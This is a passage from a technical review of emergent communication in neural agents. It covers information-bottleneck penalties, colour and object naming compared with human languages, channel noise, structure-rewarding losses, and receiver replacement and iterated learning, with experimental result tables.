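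VQ-VIB earned more reward than one-hot messages and prototypes at the same complexity. With 100 codebook vectors instead of nine, its reward came close to that of continuous messages when the target location was random. The larger codebook was better even when the penalty had pushed complexity below $\log_2 9$ bits, which nine vectors could have carried. So it seems better to start with many possible messages and penalise complexity than to start with few. Prototypes and one-hot messages gained much less from the extra symbols.

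The comparison at equal complexity is not fully reliable, because the complexity figures for these worlds are upper bounds from training. In the world with nine landmarks, the figures exceed 4 bits, although a choice among nine places needs at most 3.2. For one-hot messages, the bound compares the sender's choice with a uniform choice among all symbols. If a sender reliably uses just four of 100 symbols, the bound is 6.6 bits, although its messages carry only 2. Some of VQ-VIB's advantage could therefore come from a tighter bound.

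### Colour names in 110 languages

The colour game gives firmer evidence, because the researchers calculated how much information the messages carried. The sender saw one of the 330 colour chips, blurred by noise that imitated human perception, and the receiver chose between that chip and a distractor. The codebook had 330 vectors, so every chip could have had its own name. Tucker and colleagues fixed $\lambda_I$ at 1, trained the agents, and then raised $\lambda_C$ step by step. For each of the 110 languages, they looked for the most similar code that the agents had used along the way:

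| Agents | Dissimilarity to human colour naming | Shortfall from the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, rising price | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, rising price | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, reward only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Optimal vocabularies of Zaslavsky and colleagues | 0.18 | 0 |

Agents using one-hot messages matched human colour naming as well as VQ-VIB agents did, though none had ever seen a human colour word. The match therefore comes from the objective, not the architecture. VQ-VIB agents again earned more reward at the same complexity.

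Two features of the experiment make the match less surprising. The agents received colours as coordinates in a space designed so that distances correspond to differences people perceive, so the input already contained part of human perception. Agents with a rising penalty also produced codes at many levels of complexity, while reward-only agents covered a narrow range. With more codes to choose from, a close match for each language is easier to find. The result shows that raising the penalty takes agents through a series of human-like vocabularies, but not that any one setting gives the vocabulary a particular user needs.

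Factors other than the penalty also keep codes simple. With almost no penalty on bits, one-hot agents settled at a complexity of about 2.3 bits without a reconstruction term and 3.0 with one, far below the possible 8.4. This fits the finding of Kharitonov and colleagues that learned protocols tend to be nearly as simple as the task allows. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), agents trained only to convey which relative they meant also reached efficient trade-offs between complexity and accuracy when training stopped early. It is therefore worth measuring how many bits the messages carry before adding a penalty.

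VQ-VIB messages that lie far apart also tend to stand for colours that look very different. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that distances between messages explained 97% of the variation in distances between colours for VQ-VIB, and 76% for one-hot messages. Someone who knows what a few VQ-VIB messages mean can therefore make a reasonable guess about a new one that lies between them.

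### Names for things in photographs

Colours are an unusually tidy domain, and in that game the sender could ignore the distractor. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) used photographs instead. Both agents see two objects in a photograph, such as a batter and another baseball player, but only the sender knows which is the target. The photographs come from ManyNames, a set of 25,000 images in which about 36 English speakers named each target, though the agents never saw those names.

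Context makes a dictionary harder to write, because the best word for an object depends on what it has to be told apart from. In the colour game where the sender saw both colours, Tucker and colleagues found finer distinctions among oranges and yellows when the distractor was orange, and among purples when it was purple. Gualdoni and colleagues therefore trained agents with context but hid the distractor when they compared the code with English. They trained 270 pairs with different weights, which always added up to 1:

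| Weights | Accuracy | Mismatch with English (0 is best) | Difference from English in number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.95 | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness only | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Complexity only | 0.58 | 0.99 | 381 |
| Best match with English | 0.72 | 0.55 | 22 |

The best match had weights of 0.005 for utility, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for complexity, and all three were necessary. Its accuracy with two candidates was 0.72, which is 23 points lower than with utility alone. That drop removed half of the gain that communication gave over guessing. Gualdoni and colleagues call this accuracy high and note that people limited to single words don't reach top scores in such games either, but it is poor for someone building a system.

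Most of this loss seems avoidable if a large vocabulary is acceptable. Accuracy exceeded 0.9 when $\lambda_I$ was above 0.7, the rest of the weight was on utility and complexity was not penalised. Codes with a high $\lambda_I$ generally had a mismatch of about 0.6. Penalising complexity improved the match with English only slightly, and mainly cut the vocabulary from well over 1,500 words to roughly the 400 that English speakers used. The larger vocabulary may be the better choice if software looks up each message for the operator, but not if people have to learn the words themselves.

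Even the best code was only moderately close to English. The agents had extra words for unusual examples of a category, and the mismatch fell to 0.45 when only typical objects were counted. The vision network that processed the photographs had learned from human category labels, which could have made the codes more like English. Gualdoni and colleagues consider this influence negligible, since most of their 270 agent pairs ended up with codes quite unlike English.

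### Is a human-like code a readable one?

The match with human languages concerns which things share a name. The names themselves are still arbitrary vectors, so a person who receives vector 17 has to look up that it means dark red, as with any other code. Compression can provide a shorter dictionary whose entries correspond to concepts people already have.

The penalty also does not encourage structure within messages. Code A and code B from the section on measuring structure both give four objects four different messages, so both have a complexity of 2 bits, although only code A has one symbol for colour and one for shape. Osmelak, Xu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with real languages in *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication*. Turkish pronouns, for example, mark the person at the beginning of the word, so "sen" and "siz",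 which both mean "you", start with the same letter. The researchers shuffled such forms among a language's meanings without changing which meanings shared a form, and the bottleneck's complexity never changed.

Osmelak and colleagues then measured complexity by how quickly a neural network learned to spell the right form for each meaning. Judged on this measure and accuracy together, the real system beat 66% to 89% of the shuffled ones, depending on the type of word. An information penalty can therefore be combined with pressure for a language to be easy to learn, but cannot replace it. The question hardly arises in the VQ-VIB experiments, because each message was a single vector with no parts to combine.

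Simple codes can be harder to interpret. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, the agents that used the smallest share of their vocabulary (56%) seem to have relied on camera angle and background, which need few symbols to describe.

The most direct test with people gave a mixed result. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, trained networks to sort pictures of clothing and saved them at four stages, with different levels of complexity. They asked 80 people which of the four versions was best suited to sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other items, a question that guessing would get right 25% of the time. Of those who saw codebook vectors from a modified version of VQ-VIB, decoded into pictures, 55% chose correctly. Only 10% did when shown error scores instead. People who saw the vectors of the original VQ-VIB did not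 do significantly better than guessing.

The modified version picks a codebook vector at random, with nearer vectors more likely, and penalises the uncertainty of this choice instead of the KL bound. Each group had only 20 people, and the networks classified pictures rather than sending messages to a partner. Even so, the original version produced the human-like colour names, and people could not use its categories here, so close agreement with human naming statistics does not remove the need to test whether people can read the code.

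Translation is another way to connect people with a compressed code. In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) paired simulated English speakers with trained VQ-VIB receivers and translated the English into the agents' code. Performance improved as the code became more complex, but only up to the complexity of English, probably because the translation can't use categories finer than the distinctions English makes. A code simpler than English is too coarse to carry everything the speaker could have told the receiver.

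This suggests a practical target of as many bits as people would use to name the same things. But the people were simulated, and they sent messages rather than read them. An operator who has to understand an agent's messages might do better with a coarser code, or might learn distinctions that have no English word.

### Choosing the weights

An information penalty is most useful when inputs are continuous or too varied to list, because the right number of categories is then unknown. If the attributes and their values are known, limiting vocabulary and message length is simpler and still allows messages made of several parts.

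The experiments support starting with a codebook much larger than the final vocabulary, a substantial $\lambda_I$ and no penalty on bits ($\lambda_C = 0$). Once the reward has settled, the researcher can raise $\lambda_C$ slowly and save the agents at intervals. A single run then gives a series of codes, which people can test for readability and compare by reward. The decoder should reconstruct only what a reader would want to know. If it has to reconstruct the entire input, messages will also use bits to encode the background and distractors.

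The weights don't carry over from one task to another, because they depend on the units of reward and error. Tucker and colleagues raised $\lambda_C$ to 0.08 over 10,000 episodes in the navigation worlds and to 0.4 over 40 passes through the data in the colour game. With Gualdoni and colleagues' photographs, a weight of 0.02 was enough to shrink the vocabulary sharply.

If the penalty on information rises too fast, communication collapses. The sender uses one message for everything, and the reward drops to the level of agents that don't communicate. In the navigation worlds, one-hot messages and prototypes collapsed at a rate of increase that worked for VQ-VIB, and the penalty had to rise half as fast for them. The collapse can be fixed by returning to the last working agents and raising the penalty more slowly. In the colour game, one-hot agents often failed to learn at all unless there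 was a small penalty from the beginning.

Too little weight on informativeness is harder to notice because accuracy can still be high, but it produces a large reconstruction error. In Gualdoni and colleagues' experiment, this error was about 20 for agents trained on utility alone, compared with 0.23 for the best match with English. The utility-only agents picked the right object 95% of the time, but their messages had hardly any meaning without the pair of objects in view.

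## Noise and extra loss terms

An information penalty is the same for a structured code and an arbitrary one if both give every object its own message. Designers can encourage structure by randomly corrupting messages in the channel or by adding a loss term that rewards structure directly.

### Why random errors favour structure

Take the structured and permuted codes for red and green squares and circles from the opening section. In both, the sender transmits "aa" for a red square. If the channel damages this message, the receiver decodes it as follows:

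| Message received | Structured code | Permuted code |
|---|---|---|
| ba | red circle (shape wrong) | green circle (both wrong) |
| ab | green square (colour wrong) | green square (colour wrong) |
| bb | green circle (both wrong) | red circle (shape wrong) |

A single wrong symbol corrupts one attribute under the structured code, but under the permuted code it corrupts both if it is the first symbol. If each symbol flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the receiver gets on average $2\varepsilon$ attributes wrong with the structured code and $3\varepsilon-2\varepsilon^2$ with the permuted one. At 10% noise, these averages are 0.20 and 0.28.

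Kuciński and colleagues prove a general version of this for the loss

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[H(\rho(f',f))\big]$$

where $f$ stands for the object's attributes, $f'$ for the attributes the receiver decodes from the damaged message, $\rho$ for the number it gets wrong, and $H$ for any non-negative function that rises with that number. Messages have one symbol per attribute, and the alphabet has as many symbols as each attribute has values. Among codes that give every object its own message, the compositional ones then have the lowest loss, and no other code equals them. This holds for noise below 50% with two symbols and below 80% with five.

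The proof depends on partial credit. If the agents were rewarded only for getting both colour and shape right, the two codes would perform equally well, because at 10% noise a message in either code arrives intact 81% of the time.

Neither balanced data nor noise favours colour and shape over mixtures of the two. Kuciński and colleagues had the receiver output random combinations of colour and shape instead of the real attributes. The agents developed a code that was compositional in these combinations, and therefore not in colour and shape.

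### How much noise, and what it costs

In the main experiments, the sender saw pictures of objects with four shapes and four colours and sent two symbols. The receiver had separate outputs for shape and colour. Kuciński and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents at each noise level, with different alphabets:

| Noise | Topographic similarity, 5 symbols | Accuracy, 5 symbols | Topographic similarity, 8 symbols | Accuracy, 8 symbols |
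|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 14% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 24% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With five symbols, structure peaks at about 10% noise, where accuracy is already 8 points lower than without noise. More noise lowers both. With eight symbols, twice the number of values per attribute, noise of up to 14% does not reduce accuracy, but the gain in structure is smaller. Positional disentanglement, which matters more for writing a dictionary, rises only from 0.48 to 0.51 at that level, well within the margin of error. It reaches 0.65 at 24% noise, but accuracy falls by 5 points. With four symbols, accuracy was 0.71 even without noise, and noise brought no clear benefit.

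These accuracies were probably measured on undamaged messages. At 14% noise, about a quarter of two-symbol messages would contain an error, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.98. If so, the table shows how noise during training affects learning, and a channel that stays noisy in use would lower accuracy further.

At 16% noise with five symbols, mean accuracy was 0.84, but 47 of the 100 pairs exceeded 0.90, and the topographic similarity of those 47 averaged 0.96. Training several pairs and keeping the accurate ones is therefore better than accepting a typical result. Training without noise at first also helps. When 15% noise began after 200 of the 200,000 updates, topographic similarity and accuracy both ended at 0.85, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 when it began after 2,700.

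Noise added only modestly to the structure that the set-up already favoured. A random code with five symbols would score no more than 0.2, so most of the 0.79 scored without noise must have another source. Kuciński and colleagues identify the receiver's separate outputs as the strongest influence they studied. The structure did not extend reliably to new objects. When some combinations of colour and shape were left out of training, the agents' messages for these combinations did not follow the code's pattern until the agents had trained on the full set for about 50 more updates.

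The right noise level depends on how the noise is applied. In the experiments above, the noise changed the sender's symbol probabilities before each symbol was drawn. When noise scrambled the symbols after the draw, the useful levels were about ten times lower. A designer should therefore sweep the noise level for each implementation and stop before accuracy and structure both begin to fall.

### Does noise make messages more redundant?

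Agents could also cope with noise by repeating themselves. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the conditions of their proof, noise might favour error-correcting codes with no readable structure. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, tested this with messages of variable length. They measured redundancy as

$$R=1-\frac{H(M)}{H_{\max}(M)}$$

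where $H(M)$ is the entropy of the messages and $H_{\max}(M)$ is the most that messages of those lengths could have. If a sender with four equally likely two-bit messages repeats every symbol, so that "ab" becomes "aabb", the messages have room for four bits and carry two, and $R$ is 0.5.

The agents played a referential game with four distractors and up to five symbols per message. Depending on the version, the sender saw lists of attributes of real things or pictures of coloured shapes in different places. The channel either replaced symbols with a visible blank (erasure) or removed them without a trace (deletion).

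In experiments by Klamra and colleagues, noise mostly reduced redundancy per symbol or left it unchanged, even without a penalty on message length. They had expected noise to make the senders' messages more redundant. Structure rose in only two of the four combinations of noise type and input, with moderate erasure for attribute lists and with medium to high deletion for pictures. Accuracy fell in nearly all settings. The main exception was mild erasure with pictures, which was about as accurate as no noise, though accuracy in the picture game never exceeded 85%.

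The evidence that noise leads to structure is therefore weaker than the earlier experiments suggested. Noise also changed what the agents communicated. When the inputs were pictures, the agents often relied more on the object's location and less on its shape and colour as noise increased, which makes their messages less useful to an operator who wants to know what the object is.

Anyone logging a system with a noisy channel should record messages before they enter the channel. Messages damaged by the noise had lower topographic similarity, especially after a symbol was deleted, which shifts every later symbol forward.

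In preliminary runs by Klamra and colleagues, agents rarely developed structured codes when they got feedback only on whether the receiver had picked the right object. With feedback only on attributes, a form of partial credit, they developed more structure but sometimes no working code, so Klamra and colleagues combined both kinds of feedback.

### Rewarding structure directly

Instead of hoping that noise will produce structure, a designer can put a structure score into the loss. The usual topographic similarity has no useful gradient, because it depends on counting edits and ranking distances. Vithanage, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating language emergence by functional pressures*, replaced both steps. For every pair of objects in a training batch, they calculate the share of attributes that differ, $d^X$, and the share of message positions that differ, $d^M$. They then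 add

$$L_t = 1-r(d^X,d^M)$$

to the task loss, with a weight of 0.5. Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks. Their other loss aims for few, strong links between attribute values and symbols:

$$L_s=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i,j}|r_{ij}|-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i\log\sum_j e^{\tau|r_{ij}|}\Big)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between attribute value $i$ and $j$, a particular symbol in a particular position. $N$ is the number of attribute values, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the second term singles out the strongest correlation. The first term weakens all the correlations, and the second protects the strongest one for each value, because otherwise they could all vanish.

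Both losses require a list of every object's attributes. In reconstruction games with such lists, they improved held-out accuracy and made training faster. These are averages over two sets of objects and three learning rates, with training stopping at 99%:

| Training | Best held-out accuracy | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 94.7% | 82.5 |
| With weight decay, an ordinary regulariser | 97.4% | 78.3 |
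| With the topographic similarity loss | 98.9% | 50.3 |
| With the sparse-link loss | 99.0% | 26.0 |

The gain was largest when the channel was small or data were scarce. With a very large channel, all four methods were accurate, and the extra losses mainly saved time.

Vithanage and colleagues also used Auersperger and Pecina's harder test, in which one value appears in only three training examples. Their agents got 81% of the other combinations containing that value right with the topographic similarity loss and 79% with the sparse-link loss, compared with 42% for Auersperger and Pecina's attention architecture. This suggests that agents can do well on the test without that architecture. But Vithanage and colleagues did not test their agents without the extra losses, so other differences in training could account for part of the gain.

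Their sample messages are more informative about readability than the accuracy figures:

| Attribute values | Task loss only | Topographic similarity loss | Sparse-link loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 3, 2 | IFIIHJ | GHDDJJ | BBJBGH |
| 0, 7, 3, 2 | FIFJFE | FDDDJJ | GAJBBH |
| 7, 0, 8, 2 | GJDEAE | GFBBJJ | BBJGAJ |
| 8, 9, 8, 2 | GDGJGA | AIBBJJ | ECJGAH |

The loss with the best accuracy did not produce the most readable messages. The messages in the third column are easy to decode. "G" in first place means that the first attribute is 7, "DD" in the middle means that the third is 3, and "JJ" at the end means that the fourth is 2. The same rules fit all ten examples in the paper. If the pattern held throughout, a dictionary of 40 entries, one for each value of each attribute, would cover all 10,000 objects. The sparse-link messages are harder to decode because a final "H" occurs with three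 different values of the second attribute.

### Rewards for information and influence

Tasks in which the receiver must act need a different approach, because the receiver may start ignoring messages before the code is useful. In *Infinite use of finite means*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020) studied a grid world in which the sender gets an instruction such as "push a red circle" and the receiver has to carry it out. With a small channel, the sender often used the same message for different instructions, and the receiver settled on a fixed sequence of actions that occasionally earned a reward.

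Hazra and colleagues add a reward for information about the concepts $C$ in the instruction:

$$I(C;M)\;\ge\; H(C)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(c\mid m)\big]$$

A separate network, $q_\phi$, predicts the task and the object's properties from the message, and the sender gets a higher reward when the prediction is correct. This requires correct labels for the concepts. A further reward, $I(M;A\mid G)$, measures the message's influence as the amount of information the message $M$ provides about the receiver's action $A$, given the grid $G$. Estimating it involves sampling alternative messages and comparing the receiver's action probabilities, much as Lowe and colleagues do when they test for positive listening, so it requires access to the receiver's policy during training.

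According to *Zero-Shot Generalization using Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Emergent Protocols* (2021), a shorter paper on the method, these two rewards raised topographic similarity to about 0.9. Agents trained with them also earned more task reward and did better on held-out instructions than agents trained without them. With the two extra rewards and no task reward, topographic similarity still reached about 0.6.

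These extra loss terms produce structure, which is surprising because an arbitrary code gets the full information reward as long as every instruction has its own message. They probably do so because the network $q_\phi$ also has to learn the code, and a regular code is easier to learn, so the effect depends on the network. The influence term also rewards any change in the receiver's behaviour, helpful or not, so a designer should check that shuffling the messages lowers the task reward.

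### A language model as a prior

All the losses so far require someone to list the relevant concepts. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, propose an objective that does not. Their agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x\mid m)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(M\mid x)\,\|\,P(M)\big)$$

where $R$ is the receiver, $S$ the sender and $P$ a small language model that learns which messages are usual. The model sees only the agents' own messages, never human text. The formula resembles the penalty in VQ-VIB, but a learned distribution over sequences of symbols takes the place of a fixed Gaussian. Messages that are hard to predict cost more, so the sender has a reason to reuse familiar sequences.

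Ueda and Taniguchi show that the usual objective also contains a prior that treats all possible messages as equally likely. This is an odd assumption when length can vary, because it puts most of the probability on the longest messages. With an alphabet of ten symbols and up to five symbols per message, 90% of possible messages have five symbols.

A learned prior helps a reader by making messages divide into something like words. In human languages, the next letter tends to become harder to predict at the end of a word, and software can use this to find word boundaries. The segments it finds in ordinary learned protocols don't behave like words; for example, their number does not grow with the number of attribute values. Ueda and Taniguchi found more meaningful segments with the learned prior, and Bailey and colleagues report that topographic similarity improved for both single symbols and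 segments. Such segments would show an analyst building a dictionary where to cut the messages.

As with VQ-VIB, too strong a penalty can make communication collapse, so researchers usually start with $\beta$ well below 1 and raise it gradually.

The topographic similarity loss is the best first choice when the attributes are known, because it improved accuracy and produced messages a person can decode. Noise is worth adding if the real channel will be noisy. Without attribute labels, the language-model prior is more practical, but its results so far concern word-like segments, not whether people find such codes easier to read.

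### Fewer symbols or shorter messages?

Penalties on vocabulary size and message length can favour different codes, even though both seem to make a code simpler. Suppose a sender must describe 64 objects, each with three attributes that have four possible values. It can use four symbols in three-symbol messages, or 64 symbols in one-symbol messages. A vocabulary penalty favours the first code, which can be structured by attribute, and a length penalty favours the second, which just assigns each object its own symbol.

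Mordatch and Abbeel's agents were penalised for using a large vocabulary, whereas Vithanage and colleagues class the 2020 "least effort" penalty of Luna, Ponti and colleagues with methods that reward short messages. This difference could explain why one kind of penalty helps agents generalise and another harms them. Experiments on channel size are consistent with this explanation, since held-out accuracy rose when Kottur and colleagues restricted vocabulary and memory, and when Denamganaï and Walker allowed longer messages. These results suggest that if a least-effort penalty improves generalisation, shorter messages are unlikely to be the cause.

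Comparing results from two different tasks can't confirm this explanation. A direct test would train the same agents with each penalty, once with variable and once with fixed message length. If the difference in held-out accuracy disappears when length is fixed, the explanation is right.

If a length penalty makes the agents maximise $\log R(x\mid m)-\alpha|m|$, where $|m|$ is the number of symbols in the message, a symbol is worth sending only if it raises the log-probability of the right object by more than $\alpha$ on average. A symbol that distinguishes two equally likely shapes raises it by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the sender keeps that symbol when $\alpha=0.5$. When $\alpha=0.8$, the sender leaves out shape or, if there are spare symbols, uses symbols that each encode both shape and colour. These combined symbols preserve accuracy but make the dictionary longer, so a length penalty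 should be paired with a small vocabulary.

One good reason to use a length penalty is that it can make agents use shorter messages for common objects than for rare ones, as human languages do. According to Ueda and Taniguchi, earlier work found that agents without the penalty did the opposite, and that adding it corrected this. But the penalty can also stop communication altogether. In Klamra and colleagues' picture game, some senders learned to send nothing, which the researchers prevented by switching the penalty off for the first 250 updates.

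### When the score improves but the code does not

Once training optimises a structure score, a high score is no longer good evidence of readability. Suppose a sender takes code A, with colour first and shape second, and adds a serial number to each message, giving "aa1", "ab2", "ba3" and "bb4". This adds one to the distance between every pair of messages, which doesn't change the correlation between those distances and the attribute differences, so topographic similarity is still 1. But the receiver may be reading only the serial number, in which case an analyst could decode these recorded messages correctly and still be unable to tell the receiver about a new object.

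Topographic similarity can also reward the wrong attributes. Kuciński and colleagues' agents with scrambled labels would score well if it were measured using those labels, although nobody would recognise the concepts. *Emergent Communication* found no link between topographic similarity and generalisation with photographs, so there is little reason to train agents to maximise it there.

Vithanage and colleagues used one measure that their losses did not optimise, the number of bits needed to write down a grammar for the messages. In their largest channel, this fell from 122,000 to 21,000 with the topographic similarity loss and to 10,000 with the sparse-link loss. An artificial language with a simple grammar needed fewer than 500. The codes became much more regular, but the sparse-link loss scored better even though its sample messages are harder to read.

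The most convincing check is to test a dictionary on the receiver with objects that weren't used to build the dictionary. Randomising one message position at a time shows whether the receiver uses the symbols that the dictionary explains. In the serial-number example, scrambling the last symbol would ruin performance, while scrambling the first two would have no effect.

It also helps to train a control group with the same loss but with attribute labels shuffled among the objects. If the score on the shuffled labels rises just as much, the loss can impose almost any pattern, and a higher score is little evidence that the code suits the task. If the score rises with the real labels but results on the dictionary test do not improve, the extra term has optimised the metric without making the protocol easier to decode, and increasing its weight is unlikely to help.

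## Regularising, replacing and varying the receiver

The receiver also affects how structured a code becomes. A sender whose receiver has memorised every message gains nothing by making those messages regular. A designer can make regularity useful by limiting how closely the receiver fits the training messages, replacing it during training, or giving the sender several different receivers. Unlike a structure loss, these methods don't require a list of the objects' attributes.

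### Two parts of the loss

Rita, Tallec and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication*, split the training loss to show where the receiver comes in. In a reconstruction game, the sender chooses message $m$ for object $x$ with probability $S(m\mid x)$, and the receiver gives the object a probability $R(x\mid m)$. Both agents minimise

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x\mid m)\big]$$

For any sender there is an ideal receiver $R^*$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

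$$R^*(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\,S(m\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,S(m\mid x')}$$

Replacing $\log R$ with $\log R^*-\log(R^*/R)$ and taking averages gives

$$L=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,R(\cdot\mid m))\big]}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}$$

The information loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if the receiver interpreted every message perfectly. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the actual receiver falls short of that ideal.

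Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the sender has a separate message for each of two squares but a single message for the red and the blue circle. The sender uses the shared message half the time, and it leaves one bit open, so the information loss is 0.5 bits. If the receiver gives the shared message a 90% chance of meaning the red circle, the co-adaptation loss adds 0.37 bits. Training the receiver can remove only the co-adaptation loss. The sender can reduce the information loss by using separate messages for the circles, and the co-adaptation loss by choosing messages that the receiver already understands.

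Any code with a different message for every object has an information loss of zero, however arbitrary it is. A preference for structure can therefore come only from the co-adaptation loss. While the receiver is still learning, it probably interprets messages better if they follow patterns it has already learned, so the sender gets a higher reward for regular messages. This advantage disappears once the receiver has memorised the training messages.

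In the main experiment, objects had six attributes with ten values each, and the agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible combinations. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training and test objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on test objects, which is overfitting. The sender sent distinct messages for new objects, but the receiver could not interpret them.

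Rita and colleagues measured the two losses by freezing both agents and training a new receiver on the sender's messages until it stopped improving. The new receiver's remaining loss estimates the information loss, and the rest of the original receiver's loss is co-adaptation loss. This helps diagnose whether low held-out accuracy comes from ambiguous messages or from the receiver misinterpreting them.

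Removing the co-adaptation loss from the sender's objective lowered held-out accuracy by about 15 points, so it is not a solution. Accuracy presumably fell because the sender was no longer trained to suit its code to a learner.

### Regularising the receiver

Rita and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer. The most thorough remedy was to train a new receiver from scratch after every sender update, either for a fixed number of steps or until its accuracy on separate validation objects stopped improving.

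| Receiver | Held-out accuracy | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained continuously | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Without layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| With weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| With weight decay, without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| New each time, stopped by validation | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
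| New each time, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Bailey and colleagues saw an improvement when they removed layer normalisation from the ordinary receiver, although they list layer normalisation itself among the methods that helped.

Weight decay without layer normalisation achieved nearly four-fifths of the possible gain in accuracy without retraining receivers, but less than half of the gain in structure. Regularising the sender in a similar way did not bring comparable improvements.

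New receivers worked best with about 50 to 250 training steps each. With fewer they learned too little, and with more they overfitted. Ordinary receivers, which are never replaced, led to codes about as poor as those from the new receivers that were trained longest.

The accuracy figures are the share of attributes that a separate receiver got right after learning the finished code from the training objects. They measure how well a newcomer can learn the code, which matters for interpretability, but not how well the original pair handled new objects. The agents generally exceeded 99% accuracy on training objects, so they lost little or no task performance there.

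Topographic similarity and held-out accuracy were positively correlated in this experiment, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues had found almost no correlation. Rita and colleagues suggest that the earlier receivers were all overtrained and so varied too little for a correlation to appear. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how some of the earlier codes reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with very little structure.

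For photographs, accuracy rose most when data were scarce. Stopping new receivers early raised accuracy from 39% to 69% with 1% of a set of celebrity portraits, and from 94% to 97% with the full set. On ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose from 51% to 64% with 1% of the data and from 96% to 98% with all of it. Topographic similarity did not also rise, so these gains are not evidence of a more readable code.

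### Iterated learning

Replacing agents during training also imitates the way children learn a language from adults. Linguists had studied this process, called iterated learning, for years before Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted it to neural networks playing a referential game. (Bailey and colleagues cite this paper as "Yi et al.", after the first author's given name.) Each generation goes through these steps:

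1. Start a new sender and a new receiver with random weights.
2. Train the sender briefly to copy a record of objects and the previous generation's messages for them.
3. Let the sender play the game with the receiver, updating only the receiver.
4. Let them continue to play, updating both.
5. Show the sender every object and record its messages for the next generation.

Codes that are quick to learn survive because the copying in step 2 is incomplete. Suppose the old sender began its messages for nine red objects with "a" and its message for a tenth with "k". A new sender that trains only briefly learns the common pattern first and will probably use "a" for the tenth object too. The next generation learns from a record without the exception. Copying alone could simplify the code until every object had the same message. Such a code fails in the game, so in step 4 the agents have to restore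 the distinctions they need.

Ren and colleagues tested the assumption that agents learn structured codes faster by teaching new agents a perfectly structured code and a shuffled version with a topographic similarity of 0.21. Senders and receivers both learned the structured code faster. When a sender copied a code with little structure, the topographic similarity of its own messages first rose above that of the code it was copying, then fell back as it learned the exceptions. Copying must therefore stop early, but only after the sender has learned some of the code.

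They ran 80 generations, each with 4,000 rounds of joint play. Accuracy dropped at the start of each generation because the new agents had not fully learned the old code, but it was nearly perfect by the end. Agents that were never replaced had the lowest topographic similarity. Bailey and colleagues report that replacing both agents produced more structure than replacing only the receiver, and that more structured codes did better on held-out objects.

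Iterated learning can only strengthen patterns that the networks find easy to learn, and which patterns are easy depends on the input format. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents had to communicate how many objects of two kinds there were. Over the generations, compositional codes came to dominate when the input was a picture or a concatenation of the two numbers, but they did not develop when it was a "bag" of objects. If messages do not become more structured from one generation to the next, changing the input format may help more than adding generations.

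### Replacing receivers all at once

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, kept the sender and replaced only the receivers. The sender described one of 32 coloured shapes with two symbols, and the receiver picked it out from five candidates. Each receiver lasted for 6,000 updates, and training ran for 300,000. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times:

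| Receivers at a time | Replacement | Success just after a replacement | Final topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | no drop | 0.51 |
| 1 | every 6,000 updates | 20% | 0.59 |
| 2 | one every 3,000 updates | 55% | 0.57 |
| 10 | one every 600 updates | 82% | 0.56 |
| 10 | all at once | 20%, the rate for guessing | 0.59 |

With a single receiver, final success was about 97% whether or not the researchers replaced it. Success dropped to 20% after a replacement but exceeded 85% again before the next one.

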